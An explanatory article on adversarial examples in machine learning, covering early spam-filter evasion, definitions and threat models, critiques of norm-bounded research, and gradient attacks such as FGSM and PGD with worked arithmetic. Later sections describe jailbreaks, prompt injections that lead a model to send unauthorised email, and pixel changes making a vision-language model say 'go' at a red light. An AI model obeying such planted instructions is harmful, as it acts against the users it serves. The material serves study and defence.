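# Adversarial examples in machine learning: what they are and how familiar researchers are with them

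## Classifiers, gradients and the discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. Researchers have made them for spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognisers, but most of the work concerns programs that label photographs. The best-known example, a picture of a panda, comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the categories of a large image collection called ImageNet, labelled the picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added noise too faint for a person to see, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

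In the figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the network's top label for the noise alone is "nematode", not "gibbon", with a confidence of only 8.2%. Adding the noise changes each value in the image by at most 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* adds that the researchers altered the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. Rejecting low-confidence answers would not prevent the error, because the network gave the wrong label a far higher score than it had given the right one.

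### What a classifier computes

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that much of this research uses, has greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so each digit is a list of 784 brightness values. These run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. Colour pictures need three numbers per pixel. If x is the whole list for an MNIST digit, one can think of x as a point in a space with 784 dimensions, and of a small change to the picture as a move to a nearby point.

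A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a score for each possible label; the label with the highest score is its answer. In most image networks, a last step converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which papers report as "confidences". The decision boundary is the surface in the space of pictures where the highest-scoring label changes. The scores depend on both x and the network's parameters θ, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

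The loss, J(θ, x, y), is a single number that measures how wrong the model is on input x when the correct label is y. Image classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The model assigns "panda" a probability of 57.7% on the clean image, so the loss is −ln 0.577, or about 0.55. With the noise added, it assigns "gibbon" 99.3%, which leaves at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss is at least 4.96, about nine times as high.

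A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that a quantity depends on. Each slope is how fast the quantity rises when that number increases slightly. The loss depends on both the parameters and the pixels, so it has a gradient for each. Training holds the picture fixed and moves θ against the parameter gradient, ∇θJ, so that the loss falls. An attacker holds θ fixed and moves the pixels up the slope of the input gradient, ∇ₓJ, which makes the loss rise. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes either gradient, so anyone who has the parameters and the software to train a network has what they need to attack it. The noise on the panda is the sign (plus or minus) of each entry of ∇ₓJ, multiplied by 0.007. Goodfellow and his co-authors named this method the fast gradient sign method.

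What remains is a way to measure how large a change is. Write δ for the change, or perturbation, that the attacker adds to x. Researchers measure δ with a norm, and two norms do most of the work:

- L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the straight-line length of the whole change: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

A perturbation budget (written ε), the largest size of change that the attacker may use, is meaningful only if the norm is specified. For a four-pixel image, the change δ = (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of √(4 × 0.0001) = 0.02. Changing only one pixel, by 0.02, gives the same L2 norm but doubles the L∞ norm. For a fixed change per pixel, the L2 norm also grows with the number of pixels. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01 gives an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of √784 × 0.01 = 0.28.

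### Spam filters, 2004 and 2005

The first systematic studies of the problem were about email. A typical spam filter of the time gave each word a weight, positive if the word appeared mostly in spam and negative if it appeared mostly in legitimate mail. It added up the weights of the words in a message and blocked the message if the sum passed a threshold. Such a filter is linear, so the gradient of its score with respect to the input is the list of weights. Spammers had worked out for themselves that they could lower a message's score by padding it with words common in legitimate mail.

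In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled this contest as a game. The spammer earns 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each added word, and so will add up to 20 words. The filter's designer gains a point for each correct decision, loses one for each missed spam and loses at least ten for blocking a legitimate message. The spammer knows every weight the filter uses. On 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, an ordinary naive Bayes filter, which gets its weights by counting words, missed 94 of the spam messages. Once the spammer added the best words, it missed all 481. A filter designed to anticipate the additions missed only 93.

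The simulated spammer was still optimising against the ordinary filter and did not allow for a cleverer one, so that last number does not show a complete fix. When Dalvi and his co-authors let the two sides take turns in the version of the game with added words, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. The filter learned to treat the spammer's favourite words as signs of spam, the spammer stopped using them, and a round later the filter treated them as innocent again.

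Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that spammers know a filter's weights. Their attacker can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attack starts from a legitimate message that the filter lets through and changes it step by step towards the spam. Each step undoes one difference between the two messages, or replaces two differences with one, and is kept only if the filter still lets the message through. They proved that, against a linear filter with yes-or-no features, the final message has at most twice as many changed words as the minimum needed to get the spam through.

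They tested it on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack changed 23 words to get past a naive Bayes filter and 10 to get past a maximum-entropy filter, which sets its weights to separate the two classes directly. These attacks needed about 261,000 and 119,000 test messages, respectively. With a list of only the 1,000 most common words, they needed about 25,000 and 10,000 test messages but changed 34 and 12 words. These medians exclude the runs in which the attack failed to start, 16.3% for the first filter and 27.6% for the second.

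In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words an attacker would have to add to a message to get half of all blocked spam past a naive Bayes or maximum-entropy filter. An attacker who could send test messages needed 30 words, and one who could not needed 150 or fewer. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried it. Accuracy was also a poor guide to security. The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms, but it put larger weights on single words, and an attacker who could send it test messages needed fewer than half as many changes. Without test messages, it was somewhat harder to evade than naive Bayes.

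### Following the gradient, 2013

Linear filters were easy to attack, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better because they have no fixed list of weights from which an attacker can tell what to change. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe how Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files in 2013. The detector was a nonlinear support vector machine, a type of classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from the training points on either side. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files through, which Šrndić and Laskov attributed to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli think so few got through because the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for this one.

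The input gradient solved this problem, and it exists for any classifier whose score is smooth enough. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), including Šrndić and Laskov, used it against both kinds of classifier in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted as a preprint in 2017. Let g(x) be the detector's score, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. The attack starts at a malicious file and takes small steps against the gradient of g. Whenever a step goes beyond the permitted distance, the attack moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. It continues past the decision boundary and pushes g as low as the distance limit allows, because the defender could catch a file that only just crosses by shifting the threshold a little.

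Biggio and his co-authors tested their gradient-descent attack on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, with a detector that counted keywords in the structure of each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removal might break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear support vector machine. Nonlinear ones withstood more additions. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but this was because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the descent stopped almost at once. Adding a term that pulled the file towards regions where legitimate files are common gave the descent a direction again, and far more of the files got through. An attacker without access to the detector did almost as well by training a substitute on 100 samples. In a small demonstration on MNIST in the same paper,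 a linear classifier mistook an altered 3 for a 7, although the image looked only faintly like a 7.

### "Intriguing properties of neural networks"

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, arrived at a similar method with no attacker in mind. They wanted to know what deep networks learn, and the first half of their paper asks whether single units in a network carry meaning (no more than random combinations of units do, they found). The second half asks how stable the output is. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change in the L2 norm that produces that label:

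minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Here f is the classifier's final answer. The problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of δ and the loss measured against the wrong label l, and adjusted the weight until the network gave that label.

Biggio and Roli report that Szegedy and his co-authors expected large changes, perhaps to the background or to the shape of the object. The actual changes were almost invisible. The team found an adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network. They also altered randomly chosen pictures so that AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion, measured as the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixels, was about 0.0065.

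The digits give the clearest evidence that the direction of a change matters more than its size. A small network with a test error of 1.64% misclassified all its training images when they were altered with an average distortion of 0.058. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, many times larger, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the problem was not specific to one training run. The team called these altered images "adversarial examples".

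### Why the usual account starts too late

Many papers date the subject from this work, a December 2013 preprint often cited as 2014. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy describe it as the discovery of adversarial examples, and much of the later deep-learning literature does the same. Biggio and Roli call this the field's primary misconception. They have a stake in the matter because they both co-wrote the 2013 evasion paper, but the dates of the spam papers support them. Serban, Poll and Visser, who have no such stake, also find in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) that recent researchers on deep networks seem unaware of the earlier research.

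The gap arose because the two fields studied different problems and used different terms. Security researchers studied systems built to stop an opponent, such as spam and virus filters, and wrote about "evasion" and "good word attacks". When deep-learning researchers studied the stability of networks for any task, they called what they found "adversarial examples", so a reader who searches for that term will miss the older papers.

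This led to some duplicated work. Biggio and Roli list attacks through a stand-in model and repeated gradient steps with a projection among the ideas that deep-learning researchers rediscovered. Serban and colleagues regret the loss of the security habit of writing down a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. They also acknowledge that early security work had not adopted the idea of a minimal perturbation. This division of credit seems right. Anyone who opens an email can see twenty extra words in it, but Szegedy and his co-authors were the first to show that a change too small to see could alter a deep network's answer on nearly any picture.

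Both names are still in use. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), a security paper, defines an evasion attack as one that exploits a model with "an adversarial example". An engineer may well know only one of the names, which makes it harder to find out how many people have heard of the phenomenon.

### Other attacks on learning systems

Evasion belongs to a wider field, adversarial machine learning, and surveys of practitioners usually cover several of its attacks together. In evasion, the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something false or carries a hidden trigger. In model theft, also called model extraction, the attacker sends a model enough queries to build a working copy of it. In membership inference, the attacker works out from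 a model's outputs whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data.

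## What counts as an adversarial example

The altered panda met three conditions at once: the change was tiny, the network's label changed, and the animal was still plainly a panda. The standard definition turns these into mathematics. Let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives to a picture x, and O(x) the true label, the one that people would give. Start from a picture that the classifier gets right. An adversarial example is then an input x′ = x + δ such that:

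- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: the change stays within the budget;
- f(x′) ≠ f(x): the model's label changes;
- O(x′) = O(x): the true label does not.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls O a labelling oracle. In practice, O is a panel of people, who can also answer "none of these" when nobody could label the input. Consulting such a panel is rarely practical, so researchers seldom test the third condition. They pick an ε small enough that the true label should stay the same, and check only the other two conditions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the working definition in that form, counting x′ as adversarial if it lies within ε of a natural input and the model misclassifies it. It adds that papers differ on whether the model must also classify the original input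 correctly.

Ian Goodfellow and others proposed a broader definition in 2017, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues adopt it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) because they think what matters is that an adversary supplied the input. In symbols, the definition requires only that f(x′) ≠ O(x′), without a starting picture or a limit on how much it is changed. Much of the disagreement about adversarial examples comes from papers that use the broad definition to motivate work on the narrow one.

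### Goals, threat models and robust accuracy

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular label t, so that f(x′) = t. If a classifier labels an altered image of a panda "gibbon", an untargeted attack has succeeded, but an attack targeting "ostrich" has failed. In some systems, only one kind of error is useful to the attacker. For example, a malware author wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless, but has little reason to make a harmless program look malicious.

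Besides the attacker's goal, a threat model specifies what the attacker knows and can do. For example, the attacker might want any wrong label, have the model's parameters, and be able to change each pixel by at most 8/255. An attacker with the parameters has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access may receive the model's confidences or only its labels, and may have few queries or many. Carlini and colleagues hold defenders to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it, as with an encryption key. The same researchers also want a threat model from people with no interest in security, because without one, the claim that a model is "robust" is either impossible to refute or can be refuted by swapping in a different picture.

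Once the threat model is fixed, a single number can summarise how a model fares under it. Robust accuracy is the share of test pairs (x, y) for which

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose a model labels 95 of 100 test pictures correctly, but for 30 of those 95, some δ within the budget changes the answer. Its accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 65%. Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because δ = 0 is within every budget.

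Nobody can try every δ, and Gilmer and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning no efficient method is known. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Researchers usually test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10 for an L∞ budget of 8/255, three points above the previous best. By comparison, the best ordinary classifiers get nearly all the unaltered pictures right.

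### Small changes and invisible changes

The budget is a poor proxy for "looks the same". Suppose a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, sits on a black background, with white as 1 and black as 0. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, a person would not notice, but 20 pixels change from 1 to 0 and another 20 from 0 to 1. The L∞ norm of the change is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 norm is √40, or about 6.3. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1, which anyone can see, gives an L2 norm of only 2.8. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that slight rotations also produce large norms with little visible change.

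Models do fail on such shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cut a 224 × 224 window out of a slightly larger photograph and moved the window by one pixel, as if the camera had turned slightly. They let an attacker choose the worst such shift for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. This changed the label on about 7% of the pictures for DINOv2 and about 15% for OpenCLIP, both large vision models. The numbers that the models compute internally were even less stable. When Shifman and Weiss used these numbers to find the most similar picture in a set of 1,300, the one-pixel shift changed the result for 38% of pictures with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. The standard definition excludes most of these failures under any of the usual small budgets.

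A perturbation with a small norm can also change the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its pixels change. A model trained to ignore changes of that size still outputs "3", which is now wrong. They call this an invariance-based adversarial example. The change is within the budget and f(x′) = f(x), but O(x′) ≠ O(x).

To find out how common these are, they wrote a program that takes an MNIST digit, looks for the closest digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and alters the first digit towards the second as far as a set limit allows. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of its digits and the hand edits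 on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

Defences made this problem worse. On the digits that people agreed had changed at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model that is mathematically guaranteed to keep its answer on 87% of the MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof is correct, but the model agreed with people only 12% of the time on the 50 hand-edited digits.

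A better choice of ε would not solve this. Painting a pineapple over the goldfinch in a photograph and adding invisible random noise to the same photograph can produce changes with the same L2 norm, 19 in one example. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns a picture into one of another class. Usually some larger change, such as a shift, leaves the class unchanged. A budget ε below ε* does not cover that shift, so the model may still fail on it, while a budget above ε* requires the model to give the same answer to pictures of two different classes.

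An attack within the standard budget can leave a picture that no longer fits its original label, and this happens on CIFAR-10 as well as on MNIST, where the budget of 0.3 is nearly a third of the way from black to white. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study with people on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255, using attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. They estimate that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label, and that people would score only about 90% on the benchmark. A model with a perfect score would therefore disagree with people on about a tenth of the pictures.

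Some researchers have replaced the norm with a distance closer to human judgement. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits the size of the change using LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activity they produce in a neural network and agrees fairly well with people. But neural networks can be fooled, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often reverse the results of such measures without changing people's judgements.

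Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always puts pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as solving the whole classification task. With such a distance, one could label a single picture of each class, give every new picture the label of its nearest neighbour, and never be wrong. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluation by human judges, formally defines "unrestricted" adversarial examples, after finding that earlier papers had used the term loosely. Under its definition, these examples have no norm limit but must still be imperceptible.

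### Four hard cases

People apply the name to many inputs that meet only some of the conditions.

| Input | Small change to a starting picture? | Made to cause an error? | True label unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda with added noise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop sign with stickers | No: plainly visible, though confined to one area | Yes | Yes |
| Naturally confusing photograph | No change at all | Chosen for it, not made for it | Yes, trivially |
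| Random noise or blur | Sometimes | No | Usually |
| Unrecognisable image | No starting picture | Yes | There is no true label |

The stickers make a large change to the image in both L∞ and L2. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the attack could count as "small" if one measured only the number of altered pixels and set a generous limit. The attack clearly meets the broad definition, since drivers still read the sign as a stop sign and someone put the stickers there to fool a machine.

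*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents a collection of 7,500 unmodified photographs. The team downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, removed those that a standard network labelled correctly, and picked clear ones from the rest. This left 80 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures. A network not used in the selection labelled about 2% of the final set correctly, while the team estimated that the graduate students who built the collection would get about 90%. Despite the paper's title, the narrow definition excludes these pictures because nobody perturbed them. It is less clear whether the broad definition includes them, because that depends on why someone uploads the picture. The same photograph is surely an adversarial input if an attacker uploads it to fool a filter, but not if a tourist happens to upload it.

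Noise has the same ambiguity. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures, including blur, weather and digital artefacts. ImageNet-C measures how well a model handles corruption that wasn't chosen to fool it. That is a poor guide to the worst case, because an attacker looks for failures directly and random testing can easily miss them. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

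In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred images by random mutation, without starting from a picture of anything, and kept whichever ones a network labelled with the most confidence. Networks trained on MNIST soon labelled what looked like static or abstract patterns as digits with 99.99% confidence. When they retrained the MNIST networks to put such images in a class of their own, they could still breed new ones that fooled the retrained networks. They called the results "fooling images", and a separate name seems right because there is no δ to measure and the oracle's only possible answer is "none of these". A classifier without that option must be wrong about every such image, so the only fair criticism is that it is too confident.

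### The case against the small-change setting

Gilmer and colleagues accept that invisible changes can fool a network, but they object to the claim, common in papers on defences, that resisting such changes makes a system secure.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" starts from the premise that security research should model an attacker who could plausibly exist. It sorts attackers by how freely they can choose the input. The most constrained attacker is given a random picture and must alter it so that nobody could tell. Others need only keep the content recognisable, avoid suspicion, or deliver some content of their own, and some face no limit at all.

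The next premise is that most real attackers belong to the less constrained kinds. Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers know the stream is pirated. A spammer can write the message from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face-recognition camera. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. They also found the commonly cited examples unconvincing. For example, a person who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

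They add that an attacker who can choose the input may not need to change it. Every classifier gets some ordinary pictures wrong, so the attacker can keep submitting ordinary pictures until it misclassifies one. They call this the test set attack. Many defences against small changes make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on unaltered pictures.

They illustrated the gap with the best MNIST defence of the day, which had withstood every attack within an L∞ budget of 0.3. When they changed only the background pixels, by any amount, and left the digits legible, the defence's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries. They concluded that researchers should either defend against a realistic attacker or present their work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security.

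Goodfellow, a co-author, partly dissents in the paper. He holds that work on small changes is useful basic research if it exposes shortcomings of deep networks, and that it may matter for security later. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had already taken the errors as a sign that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts behind the labels. If a model's category "panda" were the same as ours, a change that nobody can see could not make it classify a panda as a gibbon. Such errors are informative even if there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, say that a model that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail on realistic ones, although resisting small changes does not show that it would resist a realistic attacker.

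This reply holds as long as the budget is too small to change the true label. It does not justify presenting five more points of robust accuracy as a gain in security. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the norm-bounded problem as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. That had not happened by 2018, when the best defences optimised the metric directly and seemed to fail under other threat models. The later result on invariance-based examples is worse, because progress on the toy problem did harm in that case.

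Two months earlier, David Evans, a security researcher at the University of Virginia, had raised doubts about the definition itself in a keynote talk, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018). He listed three problems with defining adversarial examples by distance. First, every model with decision boundaries has adversarial examples, since in thousands of dimensions every sample lies near a boundary. Second, the limit on the attacker is unnatural. Third, the definition gives all adversarial examples equal weight, so mistaking a lynx for a cat counts as much as mistaking a malicious file for a safe one.

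Evans contrasted this with an "oracle" definition, under which an input is adversarial if the model gives it the label the attacker wants and the behaviour we care about is unchanged. The new input need not resemble the old one in any other way. His group had used this definition on malicious PDF files. They mutated each file at random, opened the result in a virtual machine to see whether it still did its damage, and kept the variants that did. Inserting a single element was enough to get 162 of 500 files past one detector. This seems the better definition for malware, but it needs an oracle that can be run thousands of times. For images the oracle is human perception, which is impractical to consult that often, and this is a large part of why image researchers fell back on norms.

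### Models that produce text

Every definition so far assumes that an input has a right answer. That assumption is harder to apply to language models, which write free text in reply to almost anything. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers used to work on problems they could define but not solve, and now work on problems they can't define.

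Whether an image classifier's answer is wrong depends on the input. "Dog" is an error only if the picture does not show a dog, so an attacker who swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog has not caused an error. Researchers introduced the norm to rule out such swaps. A chatbot, by contrast, can produce outputs that are unacceptable whatever the user typed. The attacker does not have to preserve the meaning of an original text, so there is no δ to measure or limit to ε, and the condition that the true label is unchanged does not apply.

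The other half of the definition, that the model errs, is also hard to apply, because "harmful" has no formal meaning. Researchers at first searched replies for set phrases. Later they began asking another language model to judge, and many of these judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An input that leads to harmful text is also not always an attack, since a user who supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it has revealed no new weakness.

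Some researchers conclude the opposite, that text should be easier, because an image classifier has to output "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat, while a chatbot only has to withhold certain information in every case. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can be expressed in so many ways that it is hard to define what a chatbot must never say, let alone check that it never says it. They would like the field to return to narrow, formal sub-problems of the kind that norm-bounded perturbations once provided. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for nearly the reverse seven years earlier, though both groups want authors to say whether they are doing security or science.

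Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two kinds of attack on language models that are easy to confuse. In a jailbreak, someone writes an input that gets a model to produce content its developer meant to block. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model will read while working for somebody else, and the model acts on them. Success is often easier to define for a prompt injection, for example as the model sending an unauthorised email, than for a jailbreak, where somebody has to judge whether the output was harmful. Neither attack has a natural limit on the size or form of the input.

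Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words, fall between these two cases. In a 2026 demonstration, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* gave one such model, PaliGemma 2, a photograph of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. The model answered "stop", but after a small change to the pixels, computed from the model's own scores, it answered "go". The old definition applies almost unchanged, since the question is fixed, the change is small, and the right answer is still "stop". But more wrong answers are possible, because the model can output any word in its vocabulary. The same procedure also made it answer "eject", which was not one of the options in the question.

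*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) suggests another way to define the error for open-ended questions about a picture. In its scenario, an attacker fully controls which image the model in effect receives, while onlookers see an ordinary one. The model then accurately describes the wrong picture, so it names person B when shown person A. This also limits what such attacks can do. If a user asks who died today, and the model has access to current news and the attacker cannot change the question, no picture will make the model report the death of someone who is alive. This scenario is closer than the stop sign to the case that Gilmer and colleagues could not find, because people are looking at the same picture as the model, and an attacker who wants them to trust its answer has a reason to hide the change.

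## Attacks that use the model's gradients

An attacker who has a model's parameters can compute the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel. The best-known attacks differ in what they do with those slopes. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, sort them into two families. A fixed-budget attack looks for the change that does the most damage within a set size:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

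A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

In both problems, every pixel of x + δ has to stay between 0 and 1. The problems are related because a fixed-budget attack can succeed only if its budget is at least the size of the smallest change that flips the picture's label. If that size is 0.02, an attack with a budget of 0.03 can succeed and one with a budget of 0.01 cannot. Fixed-budget attacks use the loss because it usually changes a little with every pixel, while the label stays the same almost everywhere and then jumps at the decision boundary, so it gives no direction to move in. All the attacks only approximate a solution, and some come much closer than others.

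### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda that a network took for a gibbon, treats the loss as if it were a straight line. Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), with one slope gᵢ per pixel. For a small change δ,

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

An L∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other pixels do. The term gᵢδᵢ is therefore largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Making that choice for every pixel gives the attack:

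x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The method ignores how steep each slope is, because changing even a pixel with a tiny slope adds something to the loss, and once one pixel has changed by ε, changing others by the same amount doesn't increase the L∞ norm. Under an L2 limit, every changed pixel adds to the norm, and the same reasoning gives δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, which changes the steepest pixels most. The attacker then moves any value outside the valid pixel range to the nearest limit, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls value-clipping. To make the model predict a particular label t, the attacker measures the loss against t and steps down the slope instead of up.

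The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a linear classifier. Suppose it has 784 inputs, as for an MNIST digit, and every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. A positive score means "3" and a negative score means "7". A clean picture of a 3 scores +0.8, and the budget is ε = 0.03. The attack lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.03 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.03. Each pixel then takes 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015 off the score, which is very little, but all 784 push the same way:

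0.03 × 784 × 0.05 = 1.18.

The score drops from +0.8 to about −0.38 and the label flips, assuming no pixel starts so close to black or white that clipping limits its change. A budget of 0.021 would have been enough to flip the label.

If every pixel instead changes by the same 0.03 but with a random sign, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The net change is typically √784 × 0.0015, or about 0.04. The attack therefore moves the score √784 = 28 times as far as random noise of the same size per pixel, and the noise would need a fluctuation of about 19 standard deviations to flip the label. The gap widens as pictures get bigger, because the effect of the attack grows with the number of pixels and the effect of the noise only with its square root. With 100 times as many pixels, the ratio would be 280. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*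 proposes that the same arithmetic explains why deep networks have adversarial examples, but this further claim needs its own evidence.

For a linear model, the method gives the worst possible L∞ change because the linear approximation is exact. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% at ε = 0.25. The method also worked on nonlinear networks. At the same ε, a maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional maxout network trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87% of the altered images at ε = 0.1.

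### Many steps: projected gradient descent

A deep network's loss is curved, so the slopes at x are a reliable guide only close to x. An invented loss on two pixels shows what can go wrong. Suppose that changing the first pixel by a and the second by b changes the loss by

2a − b + 40ab,

and that each pixel may change by at most 0.1. At the starting point the slopes are +2 and −1, so the fast gradient sign method sets a = 0.1 and b = −0.1. The loss changes by 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.1. It has gone down, and the classifier is now slightly more confident in the right answer than before the attack.

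Suppose the attacker takes steps of 0.04 instead and recomputes the slopes after each one. The first step goes in the same direction as before, to a = 0.04 and b = −0.04. The slope for b is now −1 + 40 × 0.04 = +0.6, so the second step increases b. The third step would take a to 0.12, which is over the budget, so the attacker sets it back to 0.1. After five steps both pixels are at +0.1 and the loss has risen by 0.5, the largest increase possible within the budget.

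This procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attack climbs the loss; the name comes from the standard method for minimising a function under constraints.) Each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, projection means cutting each pixel back to within ε of its original value. For an L2 budget, it means shrinking the whole change δ by the factor ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever ‖δ‖₂ is larger than ε.

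The parts of projected gradient descent were all in use before 2017. Biggio and colleagues used gradient steps with a projection against detectors of malicious PDFs in 2013, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked image networks in 2016 by repeating small steps along the sign of the gradient. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the method the usual standard test by arguing that it is about as strong as a gradient-based attack can be.

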